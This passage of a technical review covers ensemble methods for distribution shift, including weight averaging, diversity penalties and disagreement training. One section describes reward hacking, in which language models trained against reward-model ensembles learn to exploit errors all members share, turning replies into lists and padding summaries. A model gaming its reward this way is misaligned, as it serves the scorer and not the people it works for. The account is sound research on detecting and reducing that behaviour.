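At the same average member loss, the mixed ensembles generally had a slightly lower ensemble loss, so their diversity helped without making any member worse. But the differences between performance bands were much larger than the gain from mixing. The ensembles with the best members performed best, on the shifted datasets as well, even though those members made nearly identical predictions, so choosing a weaker model because it is different usually makes the ensemble worse.

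The ImageNet comparison is limited because it includes only three single-architecture ensembles. Random picks within a band also show only the average effect of mixing, and carefully chosen complementary members might gain more. However, the earlier test of effective robustness suggests that any further gain would be limited, because mixed ensembles stayed on the single-model line there too.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2022), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, varied architecture, training method and training data, and found that models' errors became less correlated as their training methods differed more. Abe and colleagues describe the gains from varied architectures and procedures as marginal, and cite the paper as a case where diversity helped because some models had other training data. Unlike a new architecture, new data can make a misleading cue less predictive. For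 example, if the data includes cows away from grass, a model trained on it is more likely to learn to recognize the animal than its background.

### Averaging the weights instead of the predictions

An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times the computation for every prediction. Averaging the members' weights gives a single network of the original size, but this works only if the members are close together in weight space. In a toy network with one weight $w$ and output $w^2$, weights of 1.0 and 1.2 give outputs of 1.00 and 1.44, with a mean of 1.22, and the averaged weight of 1.1 gives 1.21. Weights of 1 and −1 both give an output of 1, but their average of 0 gives an output of 0.

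Write $\theta_m$ for the weights of member $m$ and $\bar\theta$ for the average weights. If the members are close, each one's output is roughly that of the averaged network plus a linear correction:

$$f(x;\theta_m)\approx f(x;\bar\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_m-\bar\theta).$$

The corrections cancel when averaged over the members, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The averaged network therefore predicts almost what the ensemble would, with a discrepancy that grows with the square of the largest distance $\Delta$ between a member and $\bar\theta$. For squared error and members trained in the same way, the ensemble formula then carries over with one more term:

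$$\text{expected error}=\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\operatorname{var}+\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\operatorname{cov}+O(\Delta^2).$$

Ramé and colleagues introduced this decomposition in 2022 to motivate diverse weight averaging, and called its last term locality. Members should differ in their predictions, which lowers the covariance, but have similar weights, which keeps the locality term small. Earlier methods averaged snapshots from a single training run, which have similar weights but also make similar predictions. Diverse weight averaging uses models from separate runs with different settings, such as learning rates, and starts every run from the same pretrained network to keep the weights close. Ramé and colleagues reported that it consistently beat the best earlier results on DomainBed, a benchmark in which classifiers are trained on several kinds of image and tested on a kind left out of training.

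In *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), Lion, Noci and colleagues measured how far closeness and diversity conflict. They trained groups of five small ResNets, either independently or by branching them from one network early in training and then showing each branch the data in a different order. For each group, they recorded the accuracy of the averaged predictions. They also averaged the group's weights in random proportions and compared the resulting network with the group's members.

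| Dataset | Members | Averaged predictions | Change in accuracy from averaging weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Independent | 78.2% | −68 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Early branches | 75.9% | less than 1 point |
| TinyImageNet | Independent | 62.9% | −54 points |
| TinyImageNet | Early branches | 59.8% | less than 1 point |

Independent networks make an ensemble two to three points more accurate than the early branches do, but only the early branches remain accurate when their weights are averaged. On the easier CIFAR-10, the two kinds of ensemble were nearly level, at 94.4 and 94.2 per cent. These figures are for ordinary test images, so they show the conflict between ensemble accuracy and weight averaging but not how either method performs on DomainBed.

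Averaging the weights of independent networks works poorly partly because the networks store the same features in different places. In the earlier example of two members that swap their hidden units, both compute $2x_1+3x_2$, but a network with their averaged weights computes $2.5x_1+2.5x_2$. Reordering the hidden units to match can fix this example, but in real networks it only reduced the loss. On CIFAR-100, reordering all members jointly still left a loss of 41 points.

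Lion and colleagues largely closed the gap between the two kinds of ensemble by training nearby networks to imitate the members of an independent ensemble. Diverse solutions evidently exist close together, but ordinary training from a shared starting point does not find them all.

Neither closeness nor diversity affects the bias in the formula, which includes any reliance on the background that all the runs share.

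### When optimisation causes the shift

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Developers use the scores to choose among answers or to train the language model. Both uses select for answers that the reward model overrates, so it ends up scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. A new camera location also shifts the data, but it doesn't select for a model's errors. Researchers call the result of this selection reward hacking.

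Averaging reward models reduces this problem but does not remove it, as an invented example shows. A developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 equally good answers. Each model's score contains an error shared by all the models and an error of its own, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single model overrates the chosen answer by 2.5 on average, and an average of five models overrates it by 1.9. An unlimited number of models would still overrate it by 1.8, because averaging does not reduce the shared error. With 64 candidates, even the unlimited ensemble overrates its choice by 2.3, so optimising harder cancels most of the gain from averaging.

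Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found both effects in real reward models. They pretrained T5, a language model, with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy on human preferences with five further seeds. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out preferences. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4 per cent on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining seeds ranked different summaries first out of 16 candidates more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, and so shared more errors.

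They then combined five reward models at a time. On the Reddit task, they used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the unoptimised language model. It did so 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90 per cent with one whose members differed in pretraining seed. Changing the pretraining seed also changed which part of the text collection each model was pretrained on, so different data may account for some of the gain.

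The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated, so it may have made the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, as the judge. Single reward models again did significantly worse than ensembles. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed again did better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed on the Reddit summaries, but the difference was not significant for choosing among a chat assistant's replies.

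The shared errors survived. Language models trained against the ensembles learned the habits that every member rewarded:

- About 8 per cent of the assistant replies in the preference data were lists. After training, about half were.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

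In the preference data, people liked slightly longer summaries, and all five members extended this preference to summaries far longer than those in the data. Since the members agreed, an ensemble that lowers its score when they disagree did not lower it for these summaries. Coste and colleagues were more optimistic in 2023, but they used synthetic preference labels, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human ones.

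Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, give a formula for the ceiling that shared errors impose. Suppose $m$ models each score two possible answers, and the score in favour of the right one is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. If every pair of scores has correlation $\eta$, the best weighted sum picks the right answer with probability

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}}\right),$$

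where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fraction under the root is one divided by the variance of an average of correlated members, the same variance that governs squared error in regression. With $\sigma=1$, the accuracies are:

| Correlation | 1 model | 5 models | 20 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 98.7% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 95.2% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
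| 0.5 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | 84.1% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 86.8% |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from five models to twenty adds 1.4 points, while keeping five models and cutting the correlation to 0.2 adds 5. The formula holds the quality of the individual models fixed, so it doesn't account for any quality they lose when the correlation is lowered.

Wang and colleagues also propose choosing the pool's weights with a small set of questions whose correct answers are known. A weight can be negative, which makes a reward model useful even if it scores wrong answers above right ones. They report better resistance to reward hacking, with no loss of performance, on visual questions and mathematics problems, which both have answers a developer can check. Reweighting can't correct an error that all the reward models share equally. If they all overrate lists by the same amount, dividing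 the weight differently among them won't help, and the developer can only reduce their combined influence relative to the original language model.

### Which shifts averaging can help with

Reward models share errors because they learned from the same preferences, and image classifiers that learned from the same photographs can rely on the same background cue. The bachelor's thesis *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026) tests ensembles on such a cue. Hidayat put handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, so the background alone revealed the label in training. More backgrounds per digit made this shortcut harder to learn. At test time, the digits appeared either on backgrounds that had belonged to other digits or on new ones. The networks were small LeNets trained on squared error.

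| Backgrounds per digit | Test backgrounds | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Familiar but misleading | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 4 | New | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Familiar but misleading | 71.3% | 88.4% |

An ensemble helped at intermediate numbers of backgrounds per digit. At eight, averaging reduced the share of predictions that followed the misleading background from 26.9 to 16.3 per cent. With one or two, nearly every prediction followed the background, and an ensemble did no better. With 32 or more, single networks were already above 91 per cent accurate, so averaging could add little.

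The most informative contrast is at four backgrounds per digit. A single network is wrong more than half of the time in either test, but eight networks gain 22 points on new backgrounds and less than 5 on misleading ones. This is probably largely because new backgrounds lead to varied wrong answers, while misleading ones push the networks towards the same wrong answer. Suppose the members of a large ensemble err independently and are each right 45 per cent of the time. If their wrong answers spread evenly over the other nine digits, each of those digits gets about 6 per cent of the votes and the right digit wins easily. If the wrong answers all go to the digit that the background suggests, that digit wins with 55 per cent.

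The gain depended heavily on the training loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the largest gain on misleading backgrounds was 5.3 points. Hidayat's figures imply that, with eight backgrounds per digit, a single network trained with cross-entropy was right 38.2 per cent of the time and an ensemble of eight was right 37.3 per cent of the time.

Using a larger network instead was also unreliable. With 16 backgrounds per digit, one WideResNet scored 25 points higher than a pair of smaller ones with about as many parameters in total. With eight backgrounds per digit, the same large network scored 26.6 per cent on misleading backgrounds, while the much smaller LeNet scored 71.3 per cent. Both did well on test images that kept the training backgrounds, so ordinary accuracy did not predict accuracy after the shift, although it had for resampled photographs. The data are synthetic,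 and the background predicts the label perfectly in training, which real backgrounds seldom do. Hidayat also left out runs in which the larger networks had failed to fit the task, so the comparisons between architectures are tentative.

A plain deep ensemble is a sound choice for corrupted images and newly collected photographs. Its members' errors differ enough for averaging to remove some of them, though a better single model may do as well. Shift is harder to handle when it reverses a correlation, such as the one between an animal and the grass behind it. Averaging then helps if enough members give weight to the animal to outvote the rest, which can happen when members are trained from different seeds and the shortcut is not too easy to learn. If all the members rely on the grass, averaging won't fix the problem unless at least some of them learn to use something else.

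## Can orthogonal gradients or features uncover what a model ignores?

If every ordinary ensemble member relies on the background, training another with a new random seed will not produce a better one. Orthogonality pressure is a diversity penalty that pushes the gradients, features or weights of different members towards right angles. If several features predict the label in training, members that have to use different features may together cover most of them, including one that still works after the shift. Nobody needs to know in advance which feature that is.

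### A two-feature example

In a simplified example, two numbers describe each photograph. The background $b$ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and the shape $s$ is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Every training photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so both numbers agree with the label. A network computes the score $w_b b+w_s s$ and gives "cow" the probability $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$.

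The background is much easier to read from the pixels, so the network learns it first. Once $w_b$ reaches 5, a cow on grass has a score of 5 and a probability of 0.993. The cross-entropy signal is proportional to one minus this probability, so it has fallen from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.007. This leaves almost no signal for learning the shape. A cow on the beach then has a score of −5, and the network classifies it as a camel.

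More training data of the same kind may not help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats training as compression, in which the best model minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the labels given the model. Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty per label, while the shape rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shape rule gives the shorter total once there are more than 4,500 photographs. But if the background predicts the labels as well as the shape does, the background rule gives the shorter total however many photographs there are.

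We can now train a second network with a penalty on the similarity between its gradient and the first network's. The gradient of the score with respect to $(b,s)$ is the pair of weights, which is $(5,0)$ for the first network. A second network with weights $(0,5)$ fits the training photographs equally well, and its gradient is orthogonal to the first network's. It gives the cow on the beach a score of 5 and classifies it correctly. The two networks' average probability is exactly 0.5, so their average favors neither class, but the second network has learned the feature that still predicts the label after the shift.

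### Two penalties on input gradients

Ross and colleagues call two models locally independent if the small change to an input that raises one model's output fastest leaves the other's output unchanged. The fastest way to raise $f_n$ is to move the input $x$ by a small step $\varepsilon$ along its gradient. This changes the other output by

$$f_m(x+\varepsilon\nabla f_n(x))-f_m(x)\approx\varepsilon\,\nabla f_m(x)\cdot\nabla f_n(x),$$

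which is zero when the gradients are at right angles. Their penalty for a pair of members is the squared cosine of the angle, averaged over inputs:

$$s(f_m,f_n)=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\big(\nabla f_m(x)\cdot\nabla f_n(x)\big)^2}{\lVert\nabla f_m(x)\rVert^2\,\lVert\nabla f_n(x)\rVert^2}\right].$$

The cosine also equals the correlation between the changes that a little random noise in the input causes in the two outputs.

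Teney and colleagues use the dot product itself, added up over the training examples $k$:

$$s(g_m,g_n)=\sum_k\nabla_h g_m^{\star}(h_k)\cdot\nabla_h g_n^{\star}(h_k).$$

Here $g_m$ is a small classifier, $g_m^{\star}$ is its highest class score, and $h_k$ is its input, either raw pixels or features from a larger network that all the classifiers share.

The example shows how the two penalties differ. The table compares four possible second networks with a first network whose weights are $(5,0)$.

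| Weights of the second network | Score, cow on grass | Score, cow on beach | Squared cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 | −5 | 1 | 25 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (−5, 10) | 5 | 15 | 0.2 | −25 |

All four networks fit the training photographs equally well, so they differ only in their penalty. The squared cosine is lowest for the network that uses only the shape. The dot product is lowest for a network that treats grass as evidence against a cow and compensates by relying more on the shape. In this linear example, the dot product has no lower limit.

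Ross and colleagues found it helpful to normalise the gradients by their lengths, but Teney and colleagues tried several ways of normalising them and none worked. They also found cosine distances no better than the dot product. A later version of their method, which needs fewer models, uses the squared cosine, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

### Small tables and hospital records

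Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on five standard two-class datasets, using networks with one hidden layer. To create a shift, they trained on the half of the examples closest to the centre of the data and tested on the outer half. The table gives the AUC for telling the two classes apart.

| Dataset | New seeds only | Negative correlation learning | Local independence |
|---|---|---|---|
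| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF (heart scans) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The gains on the mushroom and ionosphere data are much larger than the spread between runs, and the other gains are at most 0.01. On the ionosphere data, the correlation between members' errors fell from about 1.0 to 0.2, so the members failed on different examples. When training and test examples came from the same random split, no gain over new seeds exceeded 0.03.

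These figures are for whole ensembles, so no one had to pick out a robust member. Ross and colleagues did have to choose the penalty weight and the number of members (2, 3, 5, 8 or 13), and they used the combination with the highest AUC on validation examples. In the shifted test, those examples came from the outer half. Every method had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but an engineer without shifted data could not repeat the procedure.

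They also predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory results, vital signs and basic patient details. With more than a million records, the ensembles had an AUC of 0.750 with or without the penalty, and the weakest penalty tested did best in validation. With only 1,000 records, the AUC was 0.684 with new seeds, 0.697 with negative correlation learning and 0.711 with the penalty. When there are fewer records, more models fit the data, so members can differ more without becoming inaccurate.

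The hospital models also provide an example of feature separation in real data. High creatinine is a sign of kidney failure, but the ordinary networks tended to associate it with survival, which confused the intensive-care doctors who looked at the results. The networks relied on blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney trouble, which rises together with creatinine. Under the penalty, one member linked high creatinine with death, as the doctors expected, while other members relied on most of the remaining features.

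### Images with several cues

Teney and colleagues built collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph from CIFAR-10. In the training data, each image predicted which of two classes the collage belonged to. Each test set kept one of the four images predictive and randomised the other three. The networks were small and took raw pixels as input. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection on each test set. Random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

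| Informative image | 32 models, no penalty | 8 models, penalty | 32 models, penalty | 96 models, penalty | Trained on this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 82.1% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 59.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 50.1% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

All 32 networks relied on the digit and ignored the other cues when trained without the penalty. Adding the penalty led at least some networks to learn each of the other cues, though each network typically did well on only one test set. This is the clearest demonstration that gradient penalties can uncover features that ordinary training misses. However, the four cues occupy separate parts of the image, so orthogonal gradients can separate them by location alone.

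Two harder tests use ordinary pictures. Biased Activity Recognition contains photographs of six activities, each shown in a typical place for training and in other places for testing. Climbing, for example, is shown on rock in training and on ice in testing. PACS contains paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and a classifier trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. Teney and colleagues trained 64 small classifiers with the penalty on features from a ResNet and compared them with 64 trained without it.

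| Test and measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Activities, average member | 62.0% | 64.4% |
| Activities, ensemble | 63.1% | 66.1% |
| Activities, best member | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| PACS, average member | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS, ensemble | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| PACS, best member | 82.9% | 84.2% |

Both the average member and the best one improved, which is surprising for a method meant to produce a mixture of better and worse models. Teney and colleagues explain that ordinary models are already at the simple end of the range, so any push away from them leads to more complex models, which happen to be better on these data. They caution that more complex models will not always be better.

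Diversity may not be the only reason for the gain. On the activities, penalising large gradients or large raw scores, with no pressure to differ, produced a best member with 67.0 per cent accuracy. Teney and colleagues provide better evidence by testing models on a third set of photographs after choosing them on the PACS paintings. The AUC for recognising horses and people was 0.797 for the model trained with the diversity penalty and 0.746 for the ordinary one, and none of the alternative penalties exceeded 0.763. The best members in the tables, by contrast, were chosen on the same images used to score them. However, this test covers only one chosen model per method.

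### Information that the training data lack

Picking the best members in these tables required hindsight. Teney and colleagues state that "OOD generalization fundamentally requires information beyond i.i.d. examples", where i.i.d. examples are independent draws from one distribution, such as ordinary training data. The same activity photographs and labels could be used to train a classifier for places instead of activities. Nothing in the data favours either task, and an infinite supply of such photographs would not change that.

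In the two-feature example, the weights $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$ have the same training loss, and the penalty is symmetric between them. Training with the penalty therefore produces the shape network but does not show that it is the right one. With real data, ordinary validation may even favour the wrong network, because a blue sky can identify birds more reliably than their outlines do under the training conditions.

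Methods such as invariant risk minimisation need the extra information during training, usually as labels for the setting each example came from. The method of Teney and colleagues needs it only after training, to choose among the finished models. In the collages, a plot of each model's input gradients was enough to show which part of the image the model used.

### Right angles without new features

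Two networks can have orthogonal gradients and still make the same predictions on every real image, because their gradients may differ only in directions along which real images don't vary. For example, if we add to the two-feature example a third number $c$ that is zero in every photograph, on grass or on sand, then networks with weights $(5,0,5)$ and $(5,0,-5)$ for $(b,s,c)$ have orthogonal gradients, since $25-25=0$. But both compute $5b$ on every photograph, so both call the cow on the beach a camel.

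This is the most serious form of the objection that orthogonal gradients may select noise, because the two networks that compute $5b$ are accurate on all ordinary data. Only comparing their predictions on shifted images would reveal that they are the same. A network that relies purely on noise is less of a worry because the prediction loss discourages it. If it memorises the training examples anyway, its errors on ordinary held-out data will reveal the problem.

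Ross and colleagues raise the problem themselves and propose projecting each gradient onto the directions in which the data vary. In the example, this removes $c$ and leaves both networks with the gradient $(5,0)$, so the squared cosine is 1. In their demonstration on a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, the plain penalty changed the decision boundaries only slightly, while the projected penalty made them as different as possible. No one has a formula for these directions in photographs, so an engineer would have to estimate them, for example with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Teney and colleagues partly avoid the problem in their photograph tests by measuring gradients on features from a pretrained network, though the classifiers can then use only the information that network has kept.

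The number of inputs also affects how to interpret a similarity score. Two random directions in $D$ dimensions have an average squared cosine of $1/D$, which is about 0.0003 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. A low score on images therefore means little unless ordinary networks score much higher. Ordinary networks did score much higher in the tests with small tables, where their average squared cosines were 0.8 to 1.0 on the shifted splits.

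A gradient also describes only how a model responds to small changes in its input, whereas moving a cow to a beach is a large change. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites earlier work on adversarial examples suggesting that misaligned gradients are not enough to make an ensemble robust, and that the gradients must also change slowly as the input changes. Otherwise, two members' gradients can be orthogonal at a training image but similar at a slightly different image.

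### Features that occur together

Even when every direction matters, orthogonality may not separate the features a person would name. Suppose the background signal is three times as strong, so that $b$ is 3 for grass and −3 for sand. The weight vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ are orthogonal, and networks with these weights classify every training photograph correctly, with scores of 2 and 4 for a cow on grass. But both classify the cow on the beach as a camel, with scores of −4 and −2, because each network mixes the two features and the background dominates both mixtures.

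Ross and colleagues advise standardising the inputs because the cosine depends on their scale. In this example, that fully solves the problem. If both features have the same scale, and two linear networks fit the training photographs and are at right angles to each other, exactly one of them classifies the cow on the beach correctly. This is not guaranteed with three features, as the networks with the unused direction $c$ show.

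Teney and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee that their method separates meaningful features. They argue that, with enough models, none can be split further into simpler functions that are locally independent. This limits how much a model can mix features, but it doesn't ensure that each model corresponds to something like "animal" or "background". Training too few models may leave robust and spurious features combined in one model, while training too many may split a robust solution across several, so that one recognises cows by their heads and another by their legs. Inputs with $D$ dimensions can support at most $D$ locally independent models.

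The results fit this objection. In the collages, where the cues are physically separate, the penalty raised accuracy on house numbers by more than 30 percentage points. On the activity photographs, where people and their surroundings usually appear together, it raised the best member's accuracy by only about two points.

### Blocking what earlier models learned

Another approach is to train models one after another and push each new one to learn something different from the earlier ones. When Teney and colleagues tried this with their gradient penalty, each new model just switched to another pixel of the same digit. David Yunis had more success with a stricter method in his doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*.

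His method uses the singular vectors of each layer's weight matrix, which are input directions ranked by how strongly the layer amplifies them. The leading ones settle early in training and matter most to the network's predictions. After each round of training, Yunis collects the top three from every layer except the last, adds them as columns to a matrix $V$, and restarts from new weights. In the next round, he replaces each gradient $G$ of a weight matrix with

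$$G\,(I-VV^{\top}),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This removes the part of the gradient that lies along the stored directions, and he projects the weights in the same way. The method is a form of projected gradient descent.

He tested it on Shah and colleagues' stacked images of digits and vehicles, where ordinary networks rely only on the digit. He swapped in a digit or a photograph from the other class to find out which half a network used. In the first rounds, swapping the digit made nearly every answer wrong, and swapping the photograph changed nothing. After many rounds, swapping the photograph caused errors on more than 70 per cent of images, and swapping the digit did much less harm than before. The networks had to use up the digit's directions before they turned to the photograph, which was the harder cue, and their error on ordinary held-out images rose as they did so.

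The gain in usable information was smaller than one would expect from the swaps. Yunis trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the hidden layers of five networks. Its accuracy was 65.1 per cent with networks from early rounds and 69.3 per cent (standard deviation 3.9 points) with networks from late ones. When he treated each gradient as one long list of numbers, the networks learned almost nothing about the photographs, probably because orthogonality is so easy to satisfy in that many dimensions.

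The method did not carry over to larger networks. Yunis trained ResNet-18s on 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then fitted a linear classifier to their features on CIFAR-100 (linear probing). The ensembles had ten members, and the single wide network had about 16 times as many parameters as one member.

| Source of the features | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
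| Ensemble from new seeds | 29.8% |
| Ensemble from projected gradient descent | 30.4% |
| Ensemble with dissimilar representations (CKA) | 35.7% |

Projected gradient descent improved on new seeds by 0.6 points, little more than the variation between runs, and its members' features were about as similar to each other as those of ordinary members. Yunis suspects that each network relearned the old features in different hidden units, as in the earlier example of two members that swap their hidden units.

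He therefore turned to centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity that ignores the order of the units. Let row $i$ of $X$ hold one network's features for image $i$, and let $Y$ hold the other network's, with each column shifted to have a mean of zero. The tables $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$ then record how alike every pair of images is to each network, and

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}$$

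is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. Swapping hidden units leaves both tables unchanged, so a network cannot lower its CKA that way. Each new network trained with a penalty on its CKA with an earlier network, drawn at random at every step.

The gain of 5.9 points over new seeds is the best result for a feature penalty on this test, but it has limits. The linear classifier learned from labelled CIFAR-100 images, so the result shows that the features held more useful information, but not that the ensemble's own predictions would stay accurate under a shift without new labels. Training on only 10 classes may also leave more features unlearned than usual. Yunis tuned the penalty's weight and the layers it applied to, then reported the best setting. This favours CKA somewhat, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

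In language modelling the advantage disappeared. Yunis trained ensembles of six small models on children's stories and measured their cross-entropy on Simple English Wikipedia, where lower is better. Ensembles whose models differed only in their seeds scored 7.68. Five versions of the CKA penalty scored 7.69 to 7.72, and three versions of negative correlation learning scored 7.66 to 7.69. None of these was a significant improvement. Giving more weight to words that an earlier model had predicted poorly or with low confidence scored 7.65 at best.

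The CKA penalty did make the language models' internal features less alike, but the gradients of their prediction loss stayed as similar as before. This suggests that the models had rearranged their features without changing what they predicted. Yunis thinks that predicting the next word takes up so much of a model's capacity that little is left to represent the text differently. Wikipedia was also a hard test. If the losses are in nats, the usual unit, a uniform guess over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would score 10.8, so all of these models predicted Wikipedia poorly. Stronger models might respond differently to the penalty.

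### Making members look at different places

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, also push members' input gradients apart. They report significantly better accuracy and calibration than deep ensembles on perturbed images. Perturbing images is a different kind of shift from reversing a spurious correlation.

Gillis and Spadon put 32 classifiers with orthogonal weights on a frozen language model to sort newsgroup posts into five categories. Accuracy rose from 87.2 to 87.9 per cent. A score based on disagreement among the classifiers raised the AUC for detecting documents with shuffled words from 0.825 to 0.881. They did not measure whether the classifiers became more accurate on shifted text.

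Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, penalise overlap between saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. They use a method called GradCAM. If $M^c$ is channel $c$ of a network's feature map and $\alpha_c$ is the average gradient of the true class's score with respect to that channel, the saliency map is

$$S=\max\Big(0,\sum_c\alpha_c M^c\Big).$$

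The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the members' maps. The maps are never negative, so the penalty reaches its minimum of zero when no two members respond to the same place. In the cow-and-camel problem, one member might respond to the grass and another to the animal.

Each ensemble had five networks. The table compares an ensemble trained with the saliency penalty to a plain deep ensemble. CIFAR10-C is a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set.

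| Test | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.07% | 96.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.95% | 81.33% |
| ImageNet | 75.16% | 75.20% |
| CIFAR10-C | 67.74% | 67.96% |

All these gains are small, and those on the CIFAR datasets are within the variation between runs. On CIFAR10-C, two measures of the quality of the predicted probabilities improved slightly, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.047 to 0.048. Detection of unfamiliar images improved more. For ImageNet networks, the AUC on very different images rose from 0.827 to 0.860.

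The saliency penalty did not make the members less accurate on ImageNet, where their mean error was 25.4 per cent with or without it. In the same tests, ADP, the penalty on wrong answers, raised the members' mean error to 34.6 per cent but lowered the correlation between them from 0.94 to 0.81. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the ensemble's error was 24.9 per cent, compared with 24.8 per cent for the plain ensemble.

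Dereka and colleagues observed that the members of ordinary ensembles agree more on images where their saliency maps are similar. But making the maps less similar barely changed the correlation between members, from 0.589 to 0.593 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.937 to 0.938 on ImageNet. Networks can respond to different parts of an image and still make the same mistakes. For example, two members could satisfy the penalty by using different patches of grass, and both would still mistake the cow on the beach for a camel.

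## Does training models to disagree on unlabelled data improve robustness?

A penalty on gradients can leave two networks making the same predictions, and a penalty on their outputs for the training images pushes them away from correct answers. Rewarding the networks for making different predictions on a separate set of unlabelled images avoids both problems. Each network still has to fit the training labels, and disagreeing on the unlabelled images doesn't conflict with that.

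In the cow-and-camel problem, the unlabelled set might include cows on beaches. Two networks that rely on the background would label these photographs the same way. If they are trained to disagree, one has to find another way to fit the training labels, and the animal's shape is an obvious candidate. More photographs of cows on grass would not help, because a network that relies on the background and one that relies on the animal's shape would give them the same label.

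### Training a second model against the first

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another, a method they call D-BAT. The first model trains as usual. The second starts from new weights, and each training step uses a labelled example $(x,y)$ and an unlabelled one $\tilde x$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of "cow" that the two models give to $\tilde x$, the second model minimises

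$$\ell(h_2(x),y)+\lambda A(\tilde x),\qquad A(\tilde x)=-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models name different animals if each samples its answer from its own probabilities. Suppose the first model relies on the background and gives "cow" a probability of 0.01 for an image of a cow on a beach. If the second model also relies on the background and gives "cow" 0.01, the penalty is 3.92. The penalty falls to 0.69 if the second model is undecided and gives "cow" 0.5, and to 0.02 if it recognises the animal and gives "cow" 0.99.

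A worst-case argument motivates this loss. If some function is right on both the training data and the shifted data, it must be among the functions that fit the training labels. The first model's error on the shifted data therefore cannot exceed its largest disagreement there with any of those functions. Training the second model is an attempt to find the function that disagrees most.

Pagliardini and colleagues also prove that if colour and shape predict the training labels equally well but conflict in every unlabelled example, and the first model uses only colour, the best second model uses only shape. They advise against training both models at once because they found it unstable and it can lose the simplest solution. That solution is worth keeping because the simple feature may be the right one.

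They tested pairs of models on six datasets. In the first three datasets below, a shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly. Each stacked image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of clothing or a vehicle, and only the lower picture predicts the label at test time. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and Office-Home shows everyday objects in four visual styles. The unlabelled images came either from the test distribution or from another one, such as a third hospital.

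| Dataset | Test distribution: no penalty | Test distribution: D-BAT | Other distribution: no penalty | Other distribution: D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
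| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.3% | 88.8% |

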